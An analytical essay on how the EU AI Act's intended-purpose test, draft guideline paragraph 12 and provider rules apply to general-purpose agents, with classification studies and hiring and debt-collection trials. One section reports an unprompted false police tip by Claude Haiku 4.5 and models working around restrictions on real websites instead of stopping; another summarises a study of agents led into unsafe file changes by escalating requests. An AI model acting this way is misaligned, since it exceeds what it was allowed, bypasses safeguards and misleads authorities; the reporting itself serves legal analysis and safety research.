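Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, including the setting and conditions of use. On this wording, what customers actually do with a system is not evidence of its purpose. The European Commission accepts in its draft guidelines that a system therefore cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose includes no listed use. A high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements from the moment the provider puts it on the market.

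The approach comes from EU product safety law, and it works well for a product that does one thing. The maker of a CV ranker knows that employers will use it to rank CVs and will say so in the brochure.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but that a provider could expect, given how people behave and how other systems interact with the product. The European Commission points out that such misuse cannot make a system high-risk, because it is by definition outside the intended purpose. It matters only when the provider of a system that is already high-risk plans its risk management. For example, a company that sells exam-marking software has to consider that schools might use the marks to decide whom to expel, but a company that sells a writing assistant has no such duty, even if it knows that managers paste in staff reports and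 ask whom to fire.

Use and misuse of a general-purpose agent are hard to tell apart. If a vendor advertises an agent for any office task, that includes ranking applicants.

Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos made this objection in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), while the EU institutions were still negotiating the law. They argued that generative AI systems are not built for a specific context or conditions of use, and that their openness and ease of use let them spread on an unprecedented scale. They proposed putting such systems in a general-risk category of their own. The legislators instead added the chapter on general-purpose models and kept the purpose test for the systems that companies build on them. The objection therefore still applies to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by describing a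 use outside Annex III, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission addresses the problem in paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines. An authority following that paragraph would start by collecting what the provider has written about its product. The Commission adds contractual arrangements, terms of service and usage policies to the documents named in Article 3(12).

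The authority would then ask whether these materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and, if so, whether they consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. If they do neither, the European Commission deems the intended purpose to include high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk. Nobody has to show that the provider wanted its agent to rank applicants. The Commission says this applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

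A disclaimer does not necessarily keep an agent out of the high-risk category. Suppose a vendor's website promises an agent for "any office work" and lists the sample instruction "find the five best CVs in this folder", but its terms of service forbid customers to use the agent for employment decisions. Under paragraph 12 the agent is high-risk, because the sample promotes a use that the terms exclude. To avoid this, the vendor would at least have to remove the sample and state the exclusion in its marketing, help pages and contracts. Even then, the promise of "any office work" would be hard to reconcile with the European Commission's demand that limits be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials.

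Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the paragraph as "much-needed clarity", but it settles only part of the question they raised. Authorities may look past a disclaimer, and would consider the provider's whole presentation and the system's capabilities, but not how customers actually use the agent. Even so, a provider that sees thousands of customers using the agent to sort CVs would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

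The draft also leaves open how many of the 25 uses the presumption covers. The reference to feasible uses suggests that authorities should assess each use separately. Any agent that can open a folder of documents can screen job applications, but one without access to a camera feed cannot identify passers-by from their faces. A provider subject to the presumption could try to rely on the filter in Article 6(3), but that is nearly impossible for a product sold as able to do anything.

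### A small firm shortlists applicants

A firm with twelve employees pays for a general-purpose agent that answers emails and prepares invoices. When a job advertisement brings in 60 applications, the office manager tells the agent to read them, pick the eight best and draft rejections for the rest. This is a listed use, because the European Commission counts preparing a shortlist as evaluating candidates. It is uncertain who the provider is, and therefore who owes the heaviest duties.

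Under paragraph 12, if the vendor has marketed the agent broadly and has not excluded hiring, the vendor has been the provider of a high-risk system since the launch. The firm is a deployer. With twelve people, it can manage two of the deployer duties listed in *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a guide to the draft from the legal blog Data Protection Report: telling the people concerned about the use of AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

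If the vendor has consistently excluded hiring, its agent is not high-risk when it is sold, and Article 25(1)(c) may transfer the provider's role to whoever changed the agent's purpose. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. Data Protection Report applies this rule to companies that use general-purpose tools, or create agents, for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. On that view, the office manager's instruction made the firm the provider of a high-risk AI system.

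The law firm DLA Piper goes further in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), arguing that the user of a multi-purpose system, rather than its supplier, defines the intended purpose in the regulatory sense. That is difficult to reconcile with Article 3(12), which bases the purpose on the provider's own documents, because the office manager's instruction did not change those documents. A lawyer for the office manager's firm could argue that changing a system's purpose means something more lasting, such as building a hiring tool on top of the agent and offering it to others, and that a single instruction is at most misuse. If a court agreed, nobody would be the provider of a high-risk system, even though the agent had rejected 52 people.

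The opposing argument is that Article 25(1)(c) would achieve little for general-purpose systems if it covered only companies that repackage them. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

| What the vendor's materials contain | Provider under paragraph 12 | Provider if only stated uses count |
|---|---|---|
| "Any office task", with no mention of hiring | Vendor | Firm, or nobody |
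| Hiring forbidden in the terms of service but promoted in the marketing | Vendor | Probably the vendor, since marketing is part of the definition |
| Hiring excluded in every document | Firm, or nobody | Firm, or nobody |
| Agent sold only for bookkeeping, with no mention of hiring | Firm, or nobody | Firm, or nobody |

In the last two rows, the firm's outcome also depends on how much help it can get from the vendor. Under Article 25(2), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must cooperate, including on known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly stated that nobody is to make the system high-risk. The bookkeeping vendor, which never thought about hiring, therefore has to help the firm, while the vendor that excluded hiring in every document does not.

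A vendor of a general-purpose agent has two reasons to exclude high-risk uses clearly. It must do so to escape paragraph 12, and the same exclusion releases it from the duty to cooperate. Its customers then carry the provider's duties for a system whose training and testing they know nothing about. The Omnibus lets small companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and requires quality management only in proportion to their size, but a simpler form is little help to a firm that lacks the information to fill it in.

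The firm may have another route under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model or tool used in it to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. Unlike Article 25(2), it has no exception for suppliers that have excluded high-risk uses. It is unclear whether Article 25(4) applies when the supplied agent is the entire system rather than a part of one. A large vendor also seems unlikely to negotiate such an agreement with every small customer.

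Gardhouse and colleagues note that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers know more about how people use the system. In some settings, American software providers have passed risk management on to their users, which can make it less effective when those users lack practical control. The firm in the example controls little beyond the instruction.

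Who the provider is also affects who enforces the rules. The European Union gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems based on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, with some exceptions. If the vendor developed both the model and the agent, the AI Office would normally supervise the vendor, while a national authority would supervise the firm as deployer. If the firm is the provider, a national authority would have to examine a small employer's use of a product whose maker the authority does not supervise.

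### Whether the presumption reaches too far

The main objection to paragraph 12 is that it could make almost every general assistant high-risk. DLA Piper reads it as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it "may set a high bar". Its clients ask about tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and many providers of such products advertise them for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. A provider caught by the presumption would have to manage the risks of hiring, credit checks, exam marking and perhaps asylum cases in a single product. Virkkunen's assurance that the vast majority of AI systems fall outside the Act's main obligations might still hold, but it would be much less convincing if measured by number of users.

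The major developers' usage policies suggest that the objection is realistic. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas included employment, education, credit, insurance, migration and law enforcement, which overlap heavily with Annex III. Anthropic's September 2025 policy listed CV screening and other hiring tools among high-risk uses. It allowed them in consumer-facing products if a qualified professional reviewed the output and the customer disclosed the use of AI.

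Both policies allowed use in hiring on conditions, which makes it difficult for a provider to claim that it never foresaw that use. Requiring human review does not help either, because a supervised use stays on the list of high-risk uses. Under paragraph 12, a general-purpose agent sold on these terms would probably be high-risk for employment uses. Developers wrote these policies before the draft guidelines came out and have until December 2027 to rewrite them.

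Other developers have published less. Leon Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) and found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society. Under paragraph 12, such omissions count against a provider that markets its agent broadly, because the provider has to state the limits itself.

Another objection is that the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" comes from Article 3(13) of the Act, which concerns misuse, and the European Commission acknowledges two paragraphs earlier in its draft that foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose. The Commission also takes a narrower line in a footnote, where it states that software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a self-employed person.

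The Omnibus gives opponents of paragraph 12 another argument. It added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the ban applies if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make this a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The legislators thus treated foreseeable outcomes separately from intended purposes. They also amended Article 6 in the same law, but did not add a foreseeable-outcome test for Annex III. A provider could argue before the Court of Justice that the Commission is trying to add one through non-binding guidelines.

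The European Commission can reasonably reply that Article 3(12) includes promotional materials, so a vendor that advertises an agent for any task has stated a purpose broad enough to include ranking applicants. Foreseeability then only helps to interpret the provider's vague statement. This also explains the footnote on tenders, because that software has a stated, narrow purpose. The reply is weaker when a vendor says very little and the authority has to infer the purpose mostly from what the agent can do.

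If paragraph 12 survives, vendors will find it hard to avoid the high-risk class through a clause that few people read, which partly closes the gap that Gardhouse and colleagues identified. But a vendor can still avoid the class by consistently excluding high-risk uses, and the paragraph does not require the agent itself to refuse them. The new ban on intimate images requires more, because a provider that relies on safeguards must have technical measures that reliably prevent the outcome. The European Union's examples include refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection.

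A similar rule for hiring would be harder to apply. A filter can often recognise a nude image, whereas an instruction to compare 60 documents with a one-page description and return the best eight could concern job applicants, grant proposals or holiday rentals. The agent would have to work out from the documents what the user is doing. Current models can usually do that, but the user could make this harder by removing names and job titles first.

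### Purposes that change during use

A person can change an agent's purpose by giving it a new instruction, but the agent's behaviour can also change without one. For example, it may store notes on past cases and treat new cases differently as a result. Researchers call this behavioural drift.

Under the Act, a change to a high-risk system after its launch can be a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment to check that the system meets the requirements. Article 3(23) covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its purpose. Nannini and colleagues ask where expected adaptation ends and substantial modification begins. They wrote in April 2026 that the AI Office had published no guidance on behaviour that changes while an agent is running. The European Commission now plans guidelines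 on substantial modification.

The question also matters for agents that are not initially high-risk. Nannini and colleagues treat a customer service agent that looks up orders and processes refunds as subject mainly to transparency and data protection rules, unless it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions. Suppose a phone company lets such an agent offer payment in instalments. Over several months, the agent records which customers pay late and begins to offer instalments only to those it predicts will pay. It is now evaluating customers' creditworthiness for an essential service.

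Nobody decided on this change, but Article 25 requires somebody to have modified the purpose. The phone company did not modify anything, and the vendor sold a customer service tool. Paragraph 12 may not help either, since the vendor never presented the agent as broadly applicable. An authority could argue that the company set up the change by giving the agent a memory and the power to offer credit. That argument would be reasonable, but it goes beyond the words of the article.

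In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the philosopher of technology Ferrario (2026) examines the underlying question of when an updated system is still the same system, and argues that the Act already relies on an answer. The conformity assessment sets a baseline from the system's intended purpose and the standards for working properly. The provider monitors the system against that baseline, and if the system is substantially modified, it legally becomes another system.

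Ferrario builds on a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. In his account, an AI system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, the same commitments that define its proper working (accuracy or fairness, for instance), and the same level of success in meeting them. In one of his examples, a hospital system sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains it every night for a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system. By Ferrario's test it is a different system because its commitments have changed, unless the provider had planned for such changes in advance.

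The test depends on how precisely one describes the function. Ferrario notes that a broad description covers a wide class of artefacts and a finer one covers a narrow class. For general-purpose agents, this choice largely determines the test's result. If the function is "carry out office tasks", the agent that prepares invoices and the agent that rejects 52 applicants are the same system, and its purpose has not changed. If the function is "shortlist applicants", each new instruction may create a new system, and no regulator could assess them all. Ferrario's main practical proposal is that providers, including those of generative systems, should report intended purposes more precisely and in a form that others can test. That would help with a triage tool, but a vendor that markets its agent as having no fixed purpose has nothing precise to report.

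An agent's purpose can also shift during a single conversation. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether office agents would follow a risky request that came after a series of harmless ones. The researchers wrote 157 sequences of instructions and linked some of them to high-risk areas in the AI Act. For each sequence, an agent worked on files in an isolated workspace where its changes persisted from one instruction to the next. The agent failed only if it changed a file into a state the researchers had defined beforehand as unsafe, so saying something alarming did not count as a failure.

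Across nine models, the agents failed in 44.4% of the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. The agents neither obeyed nor refused everything, and they refused only five times in 1,020 harmless control cases that resembled risky ones.

These figures measure susceptibility to unsafe requests, and an unsafe file is not the same as a high-risk use in the legal sense. But a high-risk use can also develop gradually. The office manager could first ask the agent to rename the 60 applications, then to put the applicants' qualifications in a table, and then to mark those without a driving licence. The first two steps resemble the procedural and preparatory tasks that the filter exempts. The third step filters job applications, which the first instruction did not mention.

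Bisconti and colleagues also found that the software around a model affects its safety. In one coding tool, GPT-5.3 failed in only 3.8% of cases, although it also completed less of the harmless work. They conclude that safety is a property of the model, the software that gives it tools and permissions, and the environment in which it works, taken together. The "functionalities and capabilities" that determine which uses are foreseeable under paragraph 12 also depend on this combination. An agent that can read only a calendar cannot rank applicants, but the customer can connect it to personnel files the day after buying it.

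### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Nobody had asked it to contact the police. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Fortune*, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), and *The Business Times*, in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026), covered the reaction. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

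The EU Act did not govern this episode in Philadelphia, but the episode is a useful test of the Act's approach. A review of the model's intended purpose would not have predicted the tip, because no brochure or instruction would have mentioned reporting murders. Mentioning it would have made no difference, because sending the police a tip matches none of the five law enforcement entries in Annex III. Those entries cover tools that the police or those acting for them use, for example to evaluate evidence or to assess the risk that someone will offend. Yet a false tip could in principle lead officers to an innocent person.

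Paragraph 12 would not have added the missing entry, because it can only extend a system's purpose to uses already on the list. It might have helped indirectly. If a general-purpose agent is high-risk because of its foreseeable use in hiring, its provider must also meet requirements for logging, human oversight and risk management. Somebody who checked the logs regularly might have found the tip in less than two months.

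The test the Omnibus introduced for intimate images fits this problem better, because it depends on what a system's design makes foreseeable and whether safeguards prevent it. Anyone who gives an agent open access to the web can foresee that it may fill in a form on a real site. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

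## Sorting real systems and incidents into the categories

The European Commission estimated in the impact assessment for its 2021 AI Act proposal that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, research for the assessment estimated that compliance would cost a firm of 50 people with one product €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. A larger high-risk class would therefore be expensive, especially for small companies. Since then, researchers have tried to classify real products under the Act, and the Commission has sorted several thousand reported incidents.

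### 106 systems and the draft law

*Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* was the first large attempt to sort real systems into the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, published it in March 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the law. appliedAI took 106 systems from a public library of business uses, about ten from each of ten company functions, such as purchasing and human resources. For each one, it asked whether the product was an AI system, whether the law applied to it, whether the use was banned and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

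In a study of 106 AI systems, appliedAI classified 19 (18%) as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly banned. It could not classify the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%. It expected cautious companies to treat the unclear systems as high-risk, although its discussions with the EU institutions suggested that most would probably be low-risk.

The share of unclear cases varied by department. appliedAI could not classify seven of the ten systems in accounting and finance, compared with one of the fourteen in marketing and sales. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were high-risk and one was unclear.

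Most of the doubt came from undefined terms in the draft. For critical infrastructure, appliedAI could not tell whether the European or the national definition applied, or what counts as a safety component in something as spread out as a power grid. For law enforcement, it was unsure whether a bank that is legally required to screen payments for money laundering is acting on behalf of the authorities. The employment entry did not define "task" or explain how allocating a task differs from recommending one.

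Some of the confident classifications are also dated. appliedAI classed a tool that detects cyberattacks on an energy organisation as high-risk, while noting that the Council's draft of November 2022 would exclude it. It also classed software that searches the internet for signs that a lender's debtors may become insolvent as high-risk, if the debtors are private individuals. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines would exclude purely internal monitoring of this kind.

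The closest thing to an interviewer in the published examples was a tool that the car rental comparison site HappyCar used to hire customer service staff. Applicants recorded a one-minute video about why they wanted the job, and the software used it to produce personality and communication profiles. appliedAI classed the tool as high-risk without difficulty. But the software never replied to the applicants, so it was a scoring system that took video as input.

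The collection had grown to 641 systems by September 2024, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024).

### 628 startups and the final law

For its 2026 study, the appliedAI Institute classified German AI startups under the Act as adopted. A language model with web search collected 2,451 use cases from the public descriptions of 628 startups. Five language models then voted on the class of each use case, and two people checked the results. The institute gave each startup the class of its riskiest use case.

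The paper could not place 69 of the 628 startups in a risk category. Of the other 559, it classed 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 as subject only to transparency duties and 270 as low-risk. It found no banned systems.

The institute's figure of 25.4% does not refute the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%, although the institute concludes that this range does not apply to German AI startups. The Commission estimated a share of applications, whereas the institute counted companies and classed a company as high-risk if it had even one high-risk use case. The average startup in the sample had about four use cases. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had exactly one high-risk use case, these would make up about 6% of the 2,451 use cases, close to the bottom of the Commission's range. The real share is probably higher, since some startups build several products for the same sensitive field. The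 institute also did not consider whether any system would qualify for the filter, which would lower the count.

The unplaced share was 11%, compared with 40% in 2023. The final wording of the Act may explain some of the improvement. The method also contributed, because a majority vote usually produces an answer and the institute resolved ties in favour of the lower class.

The remaining cases were unclear mostly because facts were missing. A platform that predicts the condition of batteries could be high-risk if it has a safety function in critical infrastructure, but this was not clear from the website. Shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

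One of the products the reviewers could not classify was an AI agent that scans world news and reports on current events. The difficulty was that they could not tell whether it writes new text, which would bring transparency duties, or only selects relevant articles, rather than that it acts autonomously. More generally, the institute doubts that every system has one intended purpose, and it asks the EU for guidance on multi-purpose and multi-agent systems.

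The 111 startups that build on generative AI are the most likely to resemble agent companies. Of these, 14 (12.6%) were high-risk, half the rate of the whole sample, and 66 had transparency duties. This is weak evidence about agents, because the institute drew its sample from a 2024 survey and did not report results for agents separately.

### Whether classifiers agree

If the categories were clear, people working independently would put the same system in the same class, but few studies have tested whether they do. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts for their own readings of two open-source systems. The study mainly tested a tool that turns the Act into software requirements, and the experts' readings were a by-product.

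One of the systems ranks CVs. Its developers named the repository "hiring-agent", but its documented function is scoring. All five experts classed it as high-risk. The other system outlines structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts classed it as high-risk, one classed it as prohibited, and the fifth could not tell. Two experts commented that the documentation did not support applying the rule on biometric categorisation, which the tool had used to reach its answer.

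The agreement on the CV ranker is unsurprising given the wording of entry 4(a). The split over the scans cannot be generalised, because the researchers chose that system for being contestable. None of the experts took part as a lawyer. They had also seen the tool's output before they answered, which may have made their answers more similar.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied the people who would normally do this work. At a company with more than 100,000 staff, 78 employees each used a web tool to classify a system from their own work. The tool takes users through the Act's classification rules question by question. Eleven of the employees took part in an observed pilot, and half of those who gave an opinion afterwards felt confident using the tool on their own. Of the 67 in the main phase, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those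 21 named the question on product safety law.

The pilot participants did better when their system had a clearly defined purpose, and often struggled when it had many functions or was still in development. Several also answered questions about intended use wrongly because they considered how someone might misuse their system. General-purpose agents would presumably cause both problems. The most agent-like system in the pilot sorted incoming requests, extracted information and triggered the next step in the process. Only one person classified each system, so the pilot did not test whether a colleague would have chosen the same class.

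Language models look fairly good at the task, but the tests favor them. In the startup study, the five-model vote matched the final human label for 501 of 559 startups, or 89.6%. In 57 of the 58 mismatches, the models chose too strict a class, and in 49 of those they labeled a low-risk startup high-risk. The reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own, so the true rate of agreement may be lower. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old now.

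Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested Mistral Small 3.2, a small model that could look up the Act's articles, on 339 invented systems. Another model had written each description to fit an assigned risk class, which served as the correct answer. The tested model's F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases it found with the share of its labels for that class that were correct, was 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. The score fell to 0.65 for limited-risk systems and 0.45 for minimal-risk ones, because the model recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk cases and put most of the rest in stricter classes.

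Both tests suggest that language models err on the side of caution, so a company that relied on one could take on legal duties it does not have. But neither test measures how well a model handles contested cases, because a system invented to fit a category is usually a clear example of it.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested assistants on 110 open questions about the Act, a skill related to but different from classification. Only two of the five assistants built for regulatory work consistently beat ordinary models with search.

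None of these studies reports how people or models classify agents that interview, negotiate or decide. The German startups' 2,451 use cases may include some of these agents, but the published results do not report them separately.

### The Commission's 3,791 incidents

Incidents are another way to test the list, because they show where AI has done harm, regardless of what its provider intended. The European Commission must review the Act's lists every year. For the first review, its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) includes an analysis of all 3,791 incidents recorded from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025 in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

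The Commission sorted the incidents into six groups and gave approximate shares for some of the groups. The counts below come from those shares, so they indicate only rough sizes.

| Bin | Share | Rough count |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act's scope, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Just under 1,900 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars | About 10% | 380 |
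| Transparency duties, such as unlabelled deepfakes | Not given | About 400, together with the next row |
| Hypothetical risks that had caused no harm | Not given | See above |
| Banned practices, or similar ones | Two thirds of about 30% | 760 |
| Annex III areas | One third of about 30% | 380 |

Only the last two bins, about 1,140 incidents, were examined more closely. About 380 incidents, a tenth of the total, fell under Annex III headings.

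A "substantial portion" of those 380 incidents probably matched a listed use case. The Commission's examples include software that scans CVs, face recognition used to identify suspects, and an algorithm that wrongly flagged people on housing benefits for fraud. All of these systems assess or identify people so that somebody else can act on the results. The Commission judged some other incidents, such as those involving cameras that detect traffic offences, less serious than the listed uses. A smaller group had too little information to classify.

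A "considerable number" of incidents fell within an area but did not clearly match any use case. The Commission singles out political disinformation, mostly deepfake videos and images. Its subject falls within the area of justice and democratic processes, where the nearest entry covers systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. A campaign that spreads a fake video clearly has that aim, but the company that sold the video generator probably offered it for making videos of any kind. The generator, like a general-purpose agent, therefore probably has no stated purpose that fits the entry.

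The Commission left the question of whether some of these systems count as election tools to its guidelines, and pointed to transparency duties and other EU laws that deal with part of the problem. It did not amend Annex III, but asked national authorities to look out for systems that fall within one of the annex's areas without matching any entry.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police could belong to that group, although the Commission might have excluded it as an incident without actual harm.

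### How much the incident data can show

The OECD monitor collects incidents mainly from news reports, using language models to filter and classify events. The way a database is built strongly affects its totals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 9,218 incidents for the OECD monitor and 1,460 for the AI Incident Database. According to the paper, incidents should not be counted without regard to such differences, but even an inflated count is a reasonable lower bound for most harms because so many go unreported.

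The harms agents might cause seem especially likely to go unreported. A newspaper may write about a deepfake of a candidate, but an applicant may never find out that an interviewing agent asked the wrong follow-up question, and a borrower who agreed to a poor repayment plan has no obvious event to report. A low number of Annex III incidents is therefore weak evidence that listed or unlisted uses are safe.

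The Commission also notes that the short news summaries often lacked the facts needed for a precise assessment, so it writes of "substantial" and "small" parts instead of exact proportions. Many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and the Commission had to rely on the text of the Act alone because its guidelines were not ready. It gives no figure for how consistently its staff used the six bins.

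More news coverage would not solve this. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger dataset from sources that include 674 million news articles, and assigned each incident a risk level. Their software extracts the system, the people involved, the cause and the outcome, but has no field for the purpose the provider gave the system. For agents, an investigator would also want to know what instruction the agent received, which tools it could use and what it did at each step. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), existing databases mostly record broader features, such as the sector and the type of harm.

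Timing also limits the Commission's examples, because its window closed on 31 May 2025, before companies had deployed agents widely and more than a year before the Philadelphia tip. The examples from employment and essential services concern software that scans CVs, monitors staff or flags benefit claimants, and none involves an agent that conducted an interview or negotiated with anyone.

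## Field trials and experiments with agents in hiring, lending and bargaining

Researchers have tested agents that interview or negotiate, in one case with about 40,000 job applicants. Their results bear on whether such an agent can harm someone it never rates, which the wording of a use-case list leaves open.

An AI system can influence a person through a score, a conversation or an action. In debt collection, for example, software might rank borrowers who have missed a payment so that a human collector can phone those at the top (a score). An agent might instead phone a borrower itself and get her to promise €200 by Friday (a conversation), then block her card (an action). One agent can do all three in a single call, so the most useful experiments vary one kind of influence and hold the others constant.

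The trial registered as *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* involved 7,839 borrowers. The same team of human agents called both groups, which differed only in whether an algorithm or a person chose the borrowers to call. Most of the newer experiments study the conversation instead.

### Interviewing without scoring

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose between the two.

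The agent and the recruiters used the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants learned at the start of the agent's call that they were talking to an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a standardised test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the transcript, the recording and the test results, rated the interview on a three-point scale and decided whether to offer a job. The agent did not rate applicants, so it could affect the outcome only through the conversation.

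Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the agent and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the agent's group were also more likely to start the job (6.62% against 5.63%) and to still be in it a month later (5.42% against 4.62%). In the September 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that workers hired from the agent's group were no less productive.

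The design separates interviewing from scoring well, though not perfectly. Recruiters evaluated the applicants they had interviewed themselves, but when they evaluated one of the agent's interviews, they had never spoken to the applicant and knew that an AI had. They gave the agent's interviewees higher ratings, mostly medium instead of low, and then relied less on those ratings and more on the language test. Some of the extra offers may therefore come from recruiters judging the agent's interviews more leniently than their own. Leniency alone would probably have let in weaker hires, but among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the agent's group were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the recruiters' group.

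The transcripts suggest a more direct explanation. Half of the agent's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human recruiters' interviews. Human recruiters also ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough, while the agent did so in about 7%.

In the earlier example, two applicants both "helped run" a project, but the agent asks only one of them about the budget. Human interviewers are inconsistent in the same way, and in this trial they were more so. The average applicant was better off talking to the agent. But because the agent is more consistent, if it misunderstands a certain kind of answer, it probably does so in thousands of interviews, whereas a poor human interviewer affects only the people on one list.

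About 5% of the agent's interviews ended early because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and about 7% because the system failed. Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the agent. These applicants had lower average test scores than those who picked a human.

### Reports on candidates, and bias

A vendor can easily add an assessment to the transcript. In the experiments in *Better Together* (2025), an AI system held a structured interview with follow-up questions and then wrote a report on the candidate's skills for the recruiter. Recruiters who saw these reports chose candidates with weaker CV scores but stronger AI-assessed skills than other recruiters did. The system influenced applicants through conversation and recruiters through scores, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes and only about a quarter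 of the invited applicants completed it, so recruiters in the second experiment had no reports on most applicants.

People often blur this distinction when describing the research. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Chicago Booth's own summary of the Philippine trial, presents the trial as an evaluation of machine screening, although human recruiters made the hiring decisions.

Bias is easier to measure in selection than in conversation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, summarises an audit by Galdón-Clavell of a semi-automated public employment system. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The system appeared to treat groups equally overall, but this hid disparities by salary, by age and for people with particular combinations of characteristics. This can happen if, for example, a system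 favours women for low-paid jobs and men for well-paid ones. The audit lacked data on qualifications and on employers' later decisions, and it could not separate the effects of the software, the staff and the data. Most of the audit period also predates screening by language models, so the results are evidence about older matching systems.

New York City's audit law requires a comparison of selection rates for some hiring tools. For an interviewing agent, that comparison would reveal a problem with the questions only if the problem changed who was selected. An auditor would also need to know who received follow-up questions and whose speech the software misheard. The evidence from the Philippines is a survey in which 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the agent reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by humans. Only 14% of invited applicants completed the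 survey.

### Collecting debts by phone

The closest field evidence on the lender's agent that agrees instalments with borrowers in arrears comes from China. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a large online lender that used both AI and human callers, using data from April 2021 to December 2023. The AI caller was much more limited than current agents. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. It usually asked for payment within two hours and could extend the deadline only to the end of the day. It also listed the consequences of not paying, and might mention informing the borrower's emergency contacts, typically parents and colleagues.

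The lender's rules allowed two fair comparisons. Each month, it randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by people who were late for the second time. Humans handled half of these debts throughout, while the AI handled the other half for the first four days of calls before humans took over. The lender also left nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less in outstanding principal to the AI permanently, so the researchers could compare debts just below that limit with debts just above it.

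| Time since the missed payment | Shortfall when the AI called first, then humans | Shortfall when the AI kept the case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 12 points | Not compared here |
| About 30 days | 0.8 points | 9 points |
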